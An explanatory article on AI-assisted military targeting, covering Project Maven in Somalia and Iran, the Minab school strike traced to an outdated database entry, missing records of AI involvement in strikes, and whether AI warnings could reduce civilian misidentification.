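To find out whether a model's errors had returned to its training data, investigators would have to know which strikes the model had influenced. The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, suggests that the US military may not keep this information. He died in February 2024 in a night of strikes on more than 85 targets. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped find the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian.

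Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication anyone had used AI at any point in the targeting process. The same spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that the technology officer had described. If the military couldn't know that, the lack of any indication is only weak evidence that AI wasn't used.

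Airwars, which records civilian harm in wars, has examined hundreds of US reviews of reported civilian casualties. The reviewers assessed whether a strike harmed civilians, but none has so far investigated the technology that selected the target. They may therefore establish that a victim was a civilian without the developers ever learning that their model made a mistake.

Part of the missing record may already exist, because the US agency that runs Project Maven's imagery work has introduced a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI, according to Airwars. But a notice on an intelligence report helps only if the records of any resulting target and strike also carry it.

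Recording only that a strike involved AI would soon be of little use. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If developers discovered that one version of the program mistook a certain kind of water tank for a missile launcher, they would have to recheck thousands of strikes unless records showed which ones had relied on that version and that label. The EU's AI Act wouldn't require such records, since it excludes purely military systems.

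### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Another way to look for harm is to compare civilian deaths before and after a military starts using AI. Shabibi's investigation for Airwars, which also appeared as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), does this for Somalia. The US military introduced Maven there in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives these figures for strikes attributed to US forces:

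| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The number of deaths more than tripled, but much of the rise comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

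The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With so few strikes, chance could explain the rise. If the underlying risk hadn't changed, a difference of this size would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

The rules for strikes had also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and lower-ranking officers could approve strikes. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without AI. Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused the rise, but finds no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

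Maven may have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since one of its purposes is to find more targets faster. That would affect civilians even if the classifier didn't make more mistakes or learn from them.

The early models seem to have been poor. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that their detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%. It isn't clear whether this means recall, in which case the models would have missed most targets, or precision, in which case most of their detections would have been false. The figures also aren't specific to Somalia, the source of the first drone footage used to train Maven's models.

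### An outdated label in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the Iranian town of Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the death toll as more than 170, most of them students, while *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a page in the OECD's collection of AI incidents, gives it as more than 175. US officials told The New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible.

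The OECD page also says that Maven's recommendations contributed to the mistake, but the page is an automatically generated summary, and officials blamed human error. An analyst had written a note about the site in 2019, but it never reached the target database, so the outdated entry remained.

On that account, the wrong label came from an old record that nobody had corrected, so the error could have happened without a classifier making a false positive or being retrained on one. Better training data for Maven wouldn't have helped, because a program that ranks targets from a database can work correctly and still rank a target whose entry is wrong.

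Outdated entries accumulate even if every entry was correct at first. Suppose a database lists 10,000 military sites and 1% of them change to civilian use each year. After seven years without corrections, the share still in military use is 0.99⁷, or 93.2%, so about 680 entries are wrong. Checking random entries against recent images would reveal the problem, and a working correction system would fix each wrong entry.

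Speed makes such a check more important. According to Airwars, a former director of the agency behind Maven's imagery work said that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. An analyst who spends an hour on a target may notice a playground, but at that speed nobody looks for one unless the database already lists the building as a school.

The Minab strike could still contribute to a feedback loop if someone later used its record as a confirmed example of a military site. That seems unlikely because the attack became known worldwide. It is easier to imagine after a strike on an empty warehouse that had changed hands, because nobody would investigate.

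### The case that AI reduces misidentification

People misidentify targets without AI too, so a fair comparison would measure a classifier against the analysts it replaces. One officer who had used Lavender said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and exhaustion affect judgement, and a program has neither. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the Israeli military's claim that the Gospel, a system that identifies buildings to attack, reduces civilian casualties, and quotes critics who call the system unproven at best. Neither the officer's claim nor the military's comes with published error rates for people and machines on the same cases.

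Misidentification is a major cause of civilian harm, and researchers at CNA, which advises the US military, argue that militaries could use AI to catch it. A program could warn that civilians have entered the area, that the vehicle in view is no longer the one analysts were following, or that a building carries a protected symbol such as a red cross. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, also argues that AI can help reduce misidentification. In Minab, a program that compared old target entries with new satellite images might have detected the school.

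A false positive can kill somebody when a program selects targets, but causes a delay when the program warns against an attack. Suppose analysts propose 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a program warns about half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. If commanders drop every target with a warning, they lose 45 valid targets and avoid attacking 50 wrong ones. This reduces the share of wrong targets on the list from 10% to about 5.5%.

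Such a warning program would need the same protection from errors in its own records as a program that selects targets. The 50 wrong targets it missed would still be attacked, and if the military recorded them as valid, retraining would teach the program not to warn about similar targets. The 95 targets that commanders dropped would produce no strike records, so those records couldn't show which warnings had been right. To keep the program useful, analysts would have to investigate both the strikes that went ahead and those that the warnings stopped.
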